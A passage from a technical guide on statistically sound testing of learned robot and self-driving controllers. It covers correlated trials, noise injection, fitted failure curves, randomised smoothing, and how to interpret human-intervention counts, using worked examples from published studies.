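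Variation between training runs is sometimes small. *HIVE-Bench* (2026), which compared image-processing networks for robots in simulation, trained each controller three times. The scores had standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.7 points, and the controllers ranked in the same order every time. These scores are averages over 12 tasks, which can hide variation in single tasks. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) tested three training runs on four simulated tasks, with 40 trials per run. The final success rates were within 10 points of each other on every task.

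Controllers with similar scores in simulation can still behave differently. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some training runs taught a robot to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This worked in simulation but relied on precise timing, so it was likely to fail on real hardware. The researchers trained several networks and chose the one that succeeded most often with noise added to its commands. As with the drones, real trials of the chosen network provide little evidence about the rejected ones.

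Many careful studies still test only one training run. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026), in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, gave each of their simulated navigation networks 500 trials per main condition, so the 95% intervals extended at most 4.4 percentage points either way. But they trained each network only once, and they list variation between training runs as an open question. One of the networks was a retrained copy of a published network. The copy succeeded in 53.4% of trials with its cameras off and 29.2% with unfamiliar textures, whereas the original publication reported about 44% and 42%. The training budget and test procedure also differed, so chance in training may explain only part of these gaps. Even so, the intervals for one network would have poorly predicted the other's success rates.

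### Correlated trials and the effective number

In trials on the same day, the sun is at a similar angle, the same battery may be wearing out, and the same operator puts the objects back with the same habits. If one of these makes failure more likely, it does so for the whole group, so ten trials from that day partly repeat the same information.

The correlation ρ measures how alike the outcomes of two trials in the same block are. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if every trial in a block has the same outcome. Suppose each day is a block, and a controller fails 2% of the time on three days out of four and 33% on the fourth. Its overall failure probability is about 10%, and ρ is about 0.2.

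Suppose there are n trials in equal blocks of m, with overall failure probability p, and that different blocks are independent. Count each failure as 1 and each success as 0. One trial has a variance of p(1 − p). Each block also contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs of trials, and each pair adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The number of failures in a block therefore has a variance of

m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρp(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

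Adding up the n/m blocks and dividing by n² gives the variance of the overall failure share:

p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n.

With independent trials, the variance would be p(1 − p) divided by the number of trials. The effective number of trials is the number that makes the two variances equal:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 40 trials in four days, m is 10. If ρ is 0.2, the effective number of trials is 40 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 40 / 2.8, or about 14. For the drone with 36 successes in 40 flights, this would widen the 95% interval from 77–96% to roughly 65–98%. Any bound calculated from the failure count also has to allow for this smaller effective number, even if there were no failures.

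Adding trials on the same four days helps less and less. With ρ at 0.2, the effective number of trials can never exceed 4 / 0.2 = 20, however many are run each day. Spreading the original 40 trials over eight days raises the effective number from 14 to 22, and spreading them over 20 days raises it to 33.

A team can estimate the loss from its own results by dividing the variance of the failure counts between blocks by the variance expected from independent trials. This ratio estimates 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Cowling reports such ratios for his blocks of ten. For one set of Diffusion Policy networks, the ratio was 3.0 between training runs (ρ of about 0.22) and 2.2 between repeat tests of the same network (ρ of about 0.13), though luck could plausibly explain the second figure.

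The same calculation works for sites. The CfC drone network succeeded in 34, 38, 36 and 27 of 40 flights at the four sites. The ratio is about 4.3, so its 160 flights give roughly as much evidence about a new site as 37 independent ones would. The LSTM's results varied more, and its 160 flights are equivalent to about 11. These figures are rough because the researchers chose the sites to be different, rather than drawing them at random from places where people would use the drone. They still show that even a small correlation matters in large blocks, since ρ is less than 0.1 for the CfC network.

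Repeated starting positions can have the same effect. In the 2024 flights, each network made eight flights from each of five positions, four with each colour of target. If a network responds badly to the view from one position, it may do so in all eight flights from there.

With only a few blocks, the estimate of ρ is unreliable. If the true value is 0.2 and each of four days has ten trials, there is roughly a one in five chance that the results will vary between days no more than expected from independent trials. A small observed ratio is therefore weak evidence that the trials were independent.

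### Random order, blinding, resets and reporting by block

Suppose two controllers each fail in 10% of trials in the morning and 30% when the afternoon sun is low. A team that tests one all morning and the other all afternoon will probably conclude that the first is much better. The team could detect the problem only from the timestamps, because the controller and the light changed at the same time. If the team ran the trials in random order, each controller's expected failure rate would be 20%.

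Strictly alternating the two controllers is better than testing them in two batches, but the alternation can coincide with another regular pattern. If the operator fits a new battery before every second flight, one controller always gets the fresh battery. Randomising the order within each pair or group is safer.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a Toyota Research Institute study, grouped trials into bundles. For each bundle, the operator set up one starting arrangement and ran every controller from it once, in random order. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) used the same scheme so that changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention would affect all controllers about equally. Random order makes the comparison fair, but trials run on one day still share that day's conditions. If the whole session took place in unusually good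 light, every controller's estimated failure probability may be too low.

In his real-robot study, Cowling shuffled the order of the ACT blocks but tested different kinds of controller on different days. Light at the front camera was 223–394 lux for ACT and 117–209 lux for the controller that came closest to it. Later analysis cannot fully separate the effect of the controller from that of the light.

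A team can sometimes test a suspected shared cause directly. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four controllers on a robot arm in normal light and in less than a tenth of that light, running each one ten times at each level. No controller's score changed by more than one success. The interval for any single controller was about 40 percentage points either way, but the combined results made an average drop of 20 points or more unlikely.

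Operators can also influence results. Someone who expects a controller to do well may place the object more carefully, wait longer before stopping a run, or score an ambiguous run as a success. This may lead to more stopped runs for one controller than another, or to someone scoring the videos afterwards disagreeing with the operator more often in one direction. Cowling scored his own trials and knew which network was running. When he checked the scores against the recordings, he changed 16 successes to failures and only six failures to successes. Some of these changes corrected clerical errors, and the imbalance doesn't prove bias, but blinding helps to prevent this kind of pattern.

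*Mulligan* (2026), a study of robot data collection, kept operators blind to which controller was running by sealing the assignment until the end of each session. Blinding works less well if controllers are easy to recognise, such as when one hardly moves. In that case, a second person can score the recordings. In the Toyota study, people who hadn't run the trials rescored about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them.

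Poor resets make each trial depend on the one before. If a robot knocks an object out of place and nobody puts it back properly, the next trial starts from a harder position. Failures then tend to follow failures, which a team can check by comparing the failure rate after a failure with the rate after a success. *AutoEval* used automatic resets that worked more than 95% of the time, which still leaves an occasional bad start. The factory simulation *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) deliberately has no resets between jobs, so each job depends on the state left by earlier ones. It recommends counting a whole run as one observation, or allowing for the dependence in the analysis.

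As equipment wears, the share of trials that fail changes gradually during a test. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which tested controllers on a group of low-cost robot arms, reports that a carton and some velcro wore down during the evaluation. More seriously, it reports that the front camera at one station was misaligned for every controller except one. Success counts alone would make that controller look better even if the camera were entirely responsible for the difference. Photographs of the setup at the start of each block can reveal such a fault.

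Testing at many sites under a common procedure reduces the influence of any one site. *RoboArena* (2025) evaluates controllers across institutions, with varying tasks and scenes. Each evaluation compares two controllers without revealing which is which. This gives a broad ranking but does not estimate how often a controller fails under fixed operating conditions.

Finally, the results should show each block separately. Eight failures in 40 trials could come from two failures on each of four days, or from none on the first two days, one on the third and seven on the fourth. The overall failure rate is 20% in both cases, but in the second the team needs to find out what happened on the fourth day.

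*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) grouped its trials into 28 blocks, each with one instruction and one layout. Each of five controllers ran three times in every block under an anonymous label. To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers repeatedly drew whole blocks at random, which kept correlated trials together, and recalculated the result each time. Each controller's 84 trials provide as much information as 28 to 84 independent trials, depending on ρ, the correlation between trials in the same block.

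This method needs a reasonable number of blocks. *HolidayFactory 1.0* warns that standard corrections for dependence can be unreliable with only a few runs. A team with four days of data should publish the four daily counts and, if it can, test on more days.

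## Injecting noise at several levels

A controller that fails once in 50 runs still has about a 45% chance of completing 40 runs in a row without failing, so testers can't tell it from a controller that fails once in 50,000 by seeing 40 clean runs. To tell them apart, testers can add artificial noise, a random disturbance of known strength, to the controller's inputs or commands, which makes failures common enough to count. They can also repeat the runs at several noise levels to learn how much disturbance the controller tolerates before it starts to fail. The gap between that level and the disturbance in ordinary use is the controller's margin.

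### Where the noise enters and how long it lasts

Noise in the camera image tests the whole chain from image processing to steering. State noise changes the values the controller receives for the car's position, speed or surroundings. Command noise alters the steering or throttle command after the controller has chosen it, much as a gust of wind or a worn motor would. Testers can also delay the commands. At 100 km/h, a car travels 5.6 metres during a 0.2-second delay.

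Many tests draw a new random error for every image, and a controller that combines several images can average out much of it. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, their average over 30 images (one second of video) has standard deviation σ/√30, or about 0.18σ. *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (Hasani, 2020) found that a small network for parking a robot still worked acceptably with noise as large as its output signal. Its neurons respond gradually to their inputs, which probably filtered out most of the noise.

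Real errors often last longer than one image. Testers can imitate this by making each error depend on the one before:

eₜ = ρ × eₜ₋₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × σ × zₜ.

Here eₜ is the error added to image t, ρ is the correlation between one error and the next, and zₜ is a fresh random number with a standard deviation of 1. The error on any single image still has a standard deviation of σ, but if ρ is 0.95, the one-second average has a standard deviation of 0.80σ, more than four times as large as with independent errors. For a fault that never changes during a run, such as a misaligned camera, testers can draw one error at the start and keep it. Because the effect of a noise level depends heavily on how long the errors last, testers need to report both.

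### Choosing the levels and the number of runs

To relate a noise level to real sensor error, testers have to measure that error. For example, they can point the camera at a still scene and record how much each pixel's value varies. Suppose the standard deviation is 2% of the pixel range. When that range is scaled to 1, artificial noise with a variance of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.32, about 16 times the camera's own.

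Artificial noise also adds to the sensor's own noise. If the two are independent, their variances add, so artificial noise with the same standard deviation as the sensor's raises the total standard deviation by only 41%. Noise levels are clearer in physical units than as percentages of the sensor's range, because 5% is 5 cm for a sensor that covers 1 metre and 5 metres for one that covers 100 metres.

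The lowest noise level at which a failure occurs is a poor measure of the margin, because it depends on the number of runs. If a controller fails 10% of the time at some level, it has a 35% chance of completing ten runs at that level without failing. The level at which half the runs fail is easier to estimate and compare.

A sensible plan starts with one or two runs at widely spaced levels to find where the controller begins to struggle. The team then puts most of its runs at three to five levels across that range, plus some without noise. Runs at a level where the controller always succeeds or always fails give little information about how quickly failures increase with noise. The team should shuffle the order of the levels and use a new noise sequence for each run. To compare two controllers, it can give both the same sequence, then draw a new one for the next pair.

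### A car test with four noise levels

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of whether a very small network could keep a real car on the road when its camera images were noisy. The paper draws on Hasani's dissertation, which describes the tests in more detail.

The researchers compared four types of network:

- The neural circuit policy (NCP) had 19 neurons, with wiring loosely based on the nervous system of a roundworm. Chahine and colleagues later flew a network of this type in their drone study.
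- The LSTM had 64 neurons.
- The continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN) also had 64 neurons, which follow a differential equation.
- The convolutional network (CNN), adapted from NVIDIA's lane-keeping network, used only the current image and had no memory.

The researchers recorded about 94 minutes of human driving on a private track, using three quarters for training and the rest for validation. They chose the saved version of each network by hand, looking for a low validation error but preferring an earlier version to a much later one with a slightly lower error. This is a reasonable approach, but another team could have chosen different versions and got different crash counts.

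In each test, a Toyota Prius drove one lap of the track at 4.47 m/s, about 16 km/h. The network controlled only the steering. Whenever the car left the road, someone steered it back and recorded a crash, so one lap could include several crashes. Each network drove five laps without noise and two at each of three noise levels, for a total of 44 laps. One figure caption gives three runs per noise level instead of two. It also describes a crash as a steering command that tended to take the car off the road, a looser definition than the one in the text.

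The researchers scaled each pixel value to between 0 and 1 and added random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 (standard deviations of 0.32, 0.45 and 0.55). At the highest level, the noise would push about 36% of mid-grey pixels beyond black or white.

Hasani reports that the NCP was much less likely than the other networks to leave the road as the noise increased. He presents the crash counts only in a bar chart. To recount the crashes, other researchers would need the recordings of the drives, which the team shares only on request. In two examples at a variance of 0.3, the LSTM and the CNN left the road, while the NCP and the CT-RNN passed the same places safely. Lechner therefore overstated the problem in *New deep learning models*, an announcement from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, when he said the noise was "an insurmountable problem for other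 deep neural networks".

Two laps per level is very little evidence. A network that crashed once a lap on average would complete two laps without a crash about 14% of the time, if crashes occurred independently. The team also used the same random seed for all the networks. This makes the comparison fairer, but if both laps at a level started from that seed, the second repeated the noise of the first. Like Chahine and colleagues, the team tested only one trained network of each type.

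The LSTM had the lowest validation error on the track recordings, at 3.70, compared with 4.62 for the CT-RNN, 5.09 for the NCP and 6.44 for the CNN. A team that chose by offline error would have picked the LSTM, which drove poorly when noise was added. On a separate set of public-road recordings, the LSTM and the NCP had nearly equal errors, at 3.17 and 3.22.

The researchers also used VisualBackProp, which produces an attention map, to see which parts of the image affected each network's decisions. The method averages the activity in each image-processing layer. Starting with the last layer's average, it repeatedly enlarges the map and multiplies it by the average for the layer before. Parts of the image that strongly activate every layer appear bright in the map.

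For each of 200 images, the team used the structural similarity index to compare the maps produced with and without noise. This index multiplies measures of agreement in average brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 if the maps are identical. The NCP's maps changed least, which may help explain why it stayed on the road. However, a stable map is not necessarily a useful one, since a network that always attended to the same patch of sky would score 1 even though it ignored the road.

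Two later studies ran this type of test in a simulator. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024) counted a crash whenever the car left the road, and used noise variances of 0.1 and 0.2 that had not been part of the training. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (Farsang and Grosu, 2026) averaged results over three runs of each model and compared 1,600 pairs of attention maps. Networks with two input-dependent mechanisms for controlling how fast their neurons respond had the most stable maps in both summer and winter scenes. Networks with only one of these mechanisms did about as well as standard ones. The second study's noise comparison covers attention maps, not crashes, so it can't show whether the more stable networks also drove more safely.

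### When noise reduces one type of failure

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for buyers who can run a controller but cannot inspect it. A run fails if the controller doesn't complete its task or if its total safety cost exceeds a set budget.

They trained controllers for three simulated tasks: driving a car to goals past hazards, steering a simpler robot through a similar course, and making a four-legged robot walk within a speed limit. For each task, they trained one controller with each of four reinforcement-learning methods and did not change the controllers during testing. Two of the methods, PPO and TRPO, maximize reward alone, while the other two, their "Lagrangian" versions, also learn to limit the safety cost.

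In the main test, the team combined three levels of state noise with three of command noise, at 0, 0.05 and 0.10 of each variable's range, and ran 10,000 simulated episodes in each of the nine settings. The team calculated an upper bound on the failure probability with the exact binomial method and accepted a controller in a setting only if the bound was 5% or lower.

The bounds needed a correction because there were nine of them. If each has a 10% chance of being too low, and the chances are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one is. GS and colleagues therefore allowed each bound only about a 1.1% chance (10%/9) of being too low, which keeps the chance of any error across the nine settings to at most 10%. The correction requires many more runs, which is a problem for a small test. Even with no failures, a team would need 88 runs in each setting to get a bound of 5%, or 792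 in total. A single setting without the correction would need 45.

State noise at the 0.05 level had a dramatic effect on the car controllers:

| Training method | Task failures without noise | Task failures with noise | Safety violations without noise | Safety violations with noise | All failures without noise | All failures with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 70.1% | 19.5% | 14.6% | 19.5% | 74.5% |
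| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 83.1% | 3.7% | 18.5% | 13.7% | 85.7% |
| TRPO | 0% | 71.4% | 19.7% | 20.5% | 19.7% | 76.7% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 69.2% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 4.6% | 74.1% |

With noise, the PPO controller's recorded safety violations fell from 19.5% to 14.6%, but the car now failed its task in 70% of episodes. A tester who counted only violations would have concluded that noise made the car safer. The noise seems to have changed how the car drove in general, because the violation rate was about 14.6% both in episodes where the car completed its task and in those where it didn't. If violations had fallen only because a lost car meets fewer hazards, the rate would have been lower in the failed episodes.

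Command noise had little effect. Even at the 0.10 level, the PPO controller's overall failure rate was 20.4%, compared with 19.5% without noise. Changing the car's mass and friction by up to 25% gave rates between 18.2% and 21.6%. A five-step delay reduced the rate to 12.4%, with no task failures. A disturbance can therefore improve results, perhaps by making an aggressive controller less responsive.

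The PPO controller's failure rate also depended on the type of noise. It stayed at about 20% under deliberately chosen state disturbances of up to 0.06, but rose to 74.5% under random noise at the 0.05 level. A chosen disturbance should do more damage than a random one of the same size, so either the search for harmful disturbances was weak or the two scales represented different physical amounts. The two results can't be compared fairly using the numbers 0.05 and 0.06 alone.

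The TRPO-Lagrangian car controller shows how a small difference in failures can change the result under a strict pass mark. Without noise, it failed 460 of 10,000 episodes and was rejected with a bound of 5.10%. With command noise at 0.05, it failed 444 and passed with a bound of 4.93%. Two such tests would typically differ by about 29 failures by chance alone, so a difference of 16 gives no reason to think the noise helped.

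GS and colleagues reset the simulator and drew new noise for each episode, so the bounds are reliable for these controllers in this simulator. They have not yet tried the method on a real system.

### Fitting a failure curve

Few teams can run 10,000 trials at each level, so a team might instead test at high noise levels, fit a curve and extrapolate to estimate the failure probability without noise. Suppose a drone must fly through a doorway using a height sensor. The team adds a random error to the sensor's readings, with a standard deviation of 10, 20, 30 or 40 cm, and flies the drone ten times at each level.

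| Standard deviation of added error | Failures in 10 flights | Failures expected from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1 | 0.9 |
| 20 cm | 3 | 3.2 |
| 30 cm | 7 | 6.8 |
| 40 cm | 9 | 9.1 |

A common choice is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1:

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × s))).

Here s is the standard deviation of the added error, p(s) is the failure probability, and a + b × s is the log-odds of failure, log(p(s) / (1 − p(s))). The observed results are most likely when a = −3.79 and b = 0.151 per centimetre.

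The curve fits well and gives a useful estimate of the drone's margin from only 40 flights. The estimated noise level at which half the flights fail is 25 cm, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 30 cm.

The estimate without added noise is much less certain. At s = 0, the log-odds are −3.79, which corresponds to a 2.2% probability that the drone fails. The standard error of the log-odds is 1.20, so the 95% interval extends from −6.14 to −1.43, or from 0.2% to 19% as a probability.

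This interval also assumes that the logistic curve has the right shape, which 40 flights can't establish. A similar S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution fits just as well and predicts 1.3%. A logistic curve based on the logarithm of the noise level also fits adequately, but it always predicts a failure probability of exactly zero without noise.

Some failures may be unrelated to the noise. If the drone's software crashes on 5% of flights, this adds an average of only about half a failure to the ten flights at the lowest noise level. The team would be unlikely to notice, yet accounting for these crashes would more than double the 2.2% estimate. All these curves also assume that failures increase with disturbance, which the delayed PPO car shows isn't always true.

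Flying all 40 times without added noise would have given a better estimate of the ordinary failure probability. The 95% upper bound would be 7.2% with no failures and 11.3% with one. The fitted curve gives a corresponding bound of 14%, which depends on the curve being right. Noise tests are better for comparing margins and finding weaknesses. Reweighting the noisy flights by how likely each noise sequence is in ordinary use avoids assuming a curve, but has its own requirements.

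### What randomised smoothing can guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses noisy runs to prove a limit on how much harm a small change in the inputs can do. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed a widely used version for image classifiers in 2019, and others have since adapted the method to controllers.

Suppose a controller receives independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ on every input value, and fails with probability at most p. Now suppose something else also changes the inputs. To measure the size of the change, L, square the change in each input value, add up the squares over the whole run and take the square root. The failure probability of the noisy controller is then at most

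Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + L/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The guarantee works because the noise spreads the inputs over a wide range. If L is small compared with σ, most of the inputs that could occur after the change could also have occurred before it, so the controller's chance of failure cannot change much. The formula gives the worst case, in which the change pushes the inputs directly towards the ones that cause failure.

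If a controller completes 40 noisy runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is 7.2%. The failure probability is then at most 32% after a change with L equal to σ, and at most 71% after one twice as large. The guarantee weakens quickly as L grows, and it applies only to the controller with noise added. A team relying on it has to keep adding the noise during deployment, even if this makes the controller perform worse.

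For cameras, the permitted change is tiny. The images in the 2020 car test had 200 × 78 pixels and three colours, or 46,800 values each. At 30 images a second, a one-minute run has about 84 million values. With a noise variance of 0.1, σ is 0.32, and L reaches σ if every value changes by one part in 29,000 of the pixel range, which is less than a hundredth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Each value can change more if the change is confined to a single image, but brightening a 20 × 20 pixel patch by half the range gives an L of about 17, or 55 times σ.

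GS and colleagues point out that ReCePS, a 2023 method for smoothed controllers, guarantees a lower limit on the total reward. But a high reward doesn't ensure that a controller both completes its task and stays within its safety limits.

### Why pixel noise is a poor substitute for glare or a new road

A network can reduce independent pixel noise by averaging neighbouring pixels. Averaging a 5 × 5 patch cuts the noise's standard deviation from 0.55 to 0.11. Glare brightens neighbouring pixels together, so averaging leaves it almost unchanged. Glare can also last for many images and turn part of the picture white, which destroys the information there. Shadows have similar structure, and the 2020 team treated them separately. It drew semi-transparent black and white lines over the training images because trees shaded its track.

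A network can fail on an unfamiliar road even when every image is clear. None of the networks that the 2020 team trained on public roads drove well on its private track, where the roads were narrower and had no lane markings, so the team had to record new training data there before running the noise test.

Tolerance of one type of artificial noise doesn't even carry over reliably to another. The TRPO-Lagrangian car failed in 4.4% of episodes with command noise at the 0.10 level, but in 74% with state noise at half that level. A team worried about glare has to drive towards a low sun, or add recorded glare to the camera images, and count the failures.

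## Counting human interventions

When a team tests a learned controller on a public road, a supervisor, usually a safety driver behind the wheel, has to take control before any harm occurs. The team therefore counts these interventions instead of crashes and treats each one as a failure, assuming that harm would otherwise have followed.

A supervisor who waits to be certain of a collision will often take over too late, so a good supervisor intervenes in many situations that would have ended harmlessly. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported that Google's test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond when the car alerted them to take over. At 100 km/h, a car travels 23 metres in that time. If the controller makes a mistake without an alert, the driver also needs time to notice it.

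### Danger, caution and convenience

Some interventions prevent harm that is seconds away, such as when the car steers towards a barrier. Others are precautionary, such as when the driver doesn't trust the controller with an awkward merge ahead. Drivers also take over for convenience, perhaps to stop for fuel or to make a turn the controller wasn't designed to make.

A count of dangerous failures should include only interventions that were needed to avoid imminent danger, but often even the driver can't tell whether an intervention was needed. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla users, drivers reported taking over because they felt uncomfortable or doubted the car could complete a manoeuvre. One driver took over to avoid what looked like a head-on collision at 40 mph, but thought the car would have corrected itself.

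A team can at least record the driver's reason when an intervention happens and publish a separate count for each reason. It should also publish the total, because otherwise it could improve its record by reclassifying dangerous interventions as precautionary.

### The autonomy percentage

Bojarski and colleagues turned the number of interventions into a percentage for their 2016 lane-keeping network:

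autonomy = (1 − (interventions × 6 s) / elapsed time) × 100%.

The six seconds are the assumed time for a person to take control, return the car to the centre of the lane and restart the self-steering system. In the researchers' example, ten interventions in 600 seconds would take 60 seconds, which gives an autonomy of 90%.

With two interventions in 600 seconds, autonomy is 98%, but two events are very little evidence. If interventions occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the expected number in 600 seconds is 0.24 to 7.2, which gives an interval for autonomy of roughly 93% to 99.8%. That range runs from the driver taking over every 83 seconds on average to about every 41 minutes.

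The choice of six seconds is arbitrary. With the same two interventions, assuming three seconds would give 99%, and assuming 15 seconds would give 95%. The choice doesn't affect the ranking of controllers tested for the same time on the same route, but it makes the percentage hard to interpret on its own. High percentages also look similar even when the intervention rates differ greatly, since an autonomy of 99% corresponds to an intervention every ten minutes and 99.9% to one every 100 minutes.

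The researchers used the formula in a simulator that replayed about three hours of recorded driving, covering 100 miles. The simulator shifted each recorded image to show approximately what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering. Whenever the simulated car was more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back in the centre.

One metre is also a rough threshold. In a highway lane 3.7 metres wide, a centred car 1.9 metres wide has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so it would be slightly over the line when the simulator intervened. A real safety driver would probably act sooner, especially with a truck in the next lane. On an empty, wide road, the same deviation might not matter.

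For real drives, the researchers measured the share of time during which the car steered itself, leaving out lane changes and turns onto other roads. On a typical drive from their office to a nearby town, the share was about 98%. An hour of driving at that percentage could include 12 six-second interventions or a single 72-second one.

*A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues, 2019) lists a car that drove itself for 95% of a 1,600 km trip in 1994 and another that drove itself for 98% of a 6,000 km trip in 1995. The remaining 2% of the longer trip is 120 km of human driving. That could have been one long stretch or more than a thousand short interventions, which would imply very different levels of safety.

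### Mean distance between failures

NVIDIA's team later adopted a measure that directly reflects the number of interventions. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) divide the distance driven by the number of failures to get the mean distance between failures. On the road, a failure is an intervention the driver must make to avoid a dangerous situation.

Early versions of PilotNet, the team's lane-keeping network, drove about 10 km between failures in the centre lane of a New Jersey highway. By mid-2020, the best version averaged about 500 km between failures on highways. At 100 km/h, this fiftyfold improvement would raise the autonomy percentage only from 98.3% to 99.97%, so distance between failures is a much clearer measure for a controller that rarely fails.

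The team's 500 km figure excludes places where highways split or merge, which are among the harder parts of a trip. PilotNet used a single camera without maps, radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), so the team warned against comparing the result directly with most other published figures.

On one trip from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, the car needed one highway intervention in about 1,300 km, some of it at night and in heavy rain. A controller that failed every 10 km would have needed about 130 interventions, so the car had improved on the early versions. But the trip gives only a rough estimate of the new average distance between failures, with a 95% interval from about 230 km to more than 50,000 km.

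The team counted failures differently in its simulator. People marked the lane boundaries in the recordings, and the simulator counted a failure whenever a wheel touched one. This improved on measuring the distance from the recorded driver's path, since that driver might not have been in the centre of the lane. Touching a boundary doesn't necessarily mean a person would have had to intervene, so distances between failures in the simulator and on the road aren't directly comparable. The team's chart of its progress over the years uses the simulator's figures.

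### Interventions on a rally road

*LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues, 2022) reports the number of human interventions in each drive. The team trained networks to steer a Lexus on narrow, mostly gravel roads used for Rally Estonia, with either camera or lidar images as input. Each test was a drive in both directions along a 4.3 km section that was absent from the main training data. The car's speed was set to 80% of a human driver's speed at the same point.

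The safety driver could take over by applying force to the steering wheel if they sensed danger to the car or its passengers. If the network turned the wheel in the same direction and at the same moment as the driver, the driver applied no force and the researchers counted no intervention. They also excluded interventions at intersections and for oncoming cars, when the safety driver always took over.

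| Networks and conditions | Interventions per drive |
|---|---|
| Camera, spring, three training runs | 2, 4, 7 |
| Lidar, autumn, three training runs | 2, 2, 3 |
| Second lidar network, autumn, another day | 0 |
| Second lidar network, night, two drives | 8, 3 |
| Lidar, winter with snow, three training runs | 19, 22, 34 |

If the three camera networks all had the same intervention rate, counts as uneven as 2, 4 and 7 would still occur about a quarter of the time. A split as uneven as the 8 and 3 interventions in the two night drives would be about as likely if those two rates were equal. One drive of about 8 km is too short to rank networks this similar.

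The effect of snow is much clearer. The same three lidar networks needed 7 interventions in 25 km in autumn and 75 in 24 km in winter, about 11 times as many per kilometre. Many of the winter interventions occurred between open fields, so they weren't independent, but the rate rose sharply for every network.

The researchers also recorded the share of time the car spent more than one metre from a human driver's path. Across 17 drives, this share had almost no correlation with the distance per intervention (−0.06). One lidar network spent 4.4% of its drive beyond one metre and needed no interventions, while a camera network spent 0.7% and needed seven. The safety driver's interventions cut some deviations short, which would weaken the correlation. Even so, a controller's safety could look very different when judged by a one-metre rule in a simulator than when judged by a human supervisor's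 decisions.

Distance per intervention is also undefined for a drive without any interventions. The researchers gave such drives a value of 10 km when calculating correlations. A table of results should instead state the distance driven and the count of zero, so that readers can calculate a bound.

### How the supervisor, the reset and the route affect the count

Suppose over 10,000 km a car gets into four situations that would end in a crash unless the driver took over, and 100 that look alarming but would resolve without help. A cautious driver takes over in all four dangerous situations and 30 of the harmless ones. A relaxed driver takes over in three of the dangerous ones and two of the harmless ones.

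The cautious driver records 34 interventions, or one every 294 km. The relaxed driver records five, or one every 2,000 km, and has a crash. If a team reported only interventions, the same controller would look almost seven times better with the relaxed driver.

More generally, the expected number of interventions is

N = q × D + f × H,

where D is the number of dangerous situations, H is the number of harmless but alarming ones, and q and f are the shares of each in which the driver takes over. If engineers removed all four dangerous faults, the cautious driver's count would fall only from 34 to 30. Once a controller is fairly safe, the number of interventions may depend more on the driver's caution than on the remaining danger. The driver may also become less attentive after hundreds of uneventful kilometres, which lowers q just when a failure would be most surprising.

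The count also depends on how the car returns to self-driving. Suppose a controller drifts outwards at half a metre per second throughout a nine-second bend. A simulator that instantly recentres the car whenever it is one metre off will count four interventions, at two, four, six and eight seconds. A human who takes over after two seconds and drives for six will hand back control one second before the bend ends, so the same fault counts as one intervention. If the driver waits until after the bend, the test also misses any other fault the controller might have shown in the rest of it.

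To reduce this problem, a team can count all interventions at one bend or junction as a single failure, provided it sets the rule beforehand. It should subtract the distance driven by the human from the total, since the controller couldn't have failed there.

The choice of route can make an even bigger difference. Suppose a controller needs an intervention every 10,000 miles in the suburbs and every 1,000 miles in a city centre. A company that does 90% of its testing in the suburbs will average one intervention every 5,300 miles, while a company that does 90% in the city will average one every 1,100 miles with the same controller.

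Engineers can also tune a controller to the test route. Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in 2017, the PilotNet team trained its network on data from the demonstration course. When the weather cleared and workers changed the fencing and banners, the car no longer stayed in its lanes. The team retrained the network on site, and the car drove well throughout the event. A low number of interventions on that course would have been weak evidence of how well the car would drive on other roads.

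### Replaying the moment without the intervention

After an intervention, nobody can observe what the controller would have done next, so some teams try to find out by simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains how the self-driving company Waymo does this. Engineers start with the recorded movements of the car and other road users up to the moment the driver took over. They simulate the next few seconds with the controller still driving, and check for collisions and near misses.

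Engineers use individual replays to find faults and test software changes. Waymo also combines the results into overall measures of road performance. In the example above, perfect replays would separate the cautious driver's four necessary interventions from the 30 unnecessary ones.

A replay depends on assumptions about how other people would have behaved. Suppose the test driver brakes for a cyclist, who then crosses in front of the car. If the replay keeps the cyclist's recorded movements but removes the braking, it may show a collision, even though the real cyclist would have waited for a car that wasn't slowing down. A replay can also miss a collision if another driver swerved only because the test driver did.

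*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) limits its replays to a short period and assumes that other road users' behaviour is fixed during it. Drivers take about a second to perceive and react to a change, so they have little time to respond within that period. Over several seconds, the assumption is much weaker, and the simulator needs a model of how people react.

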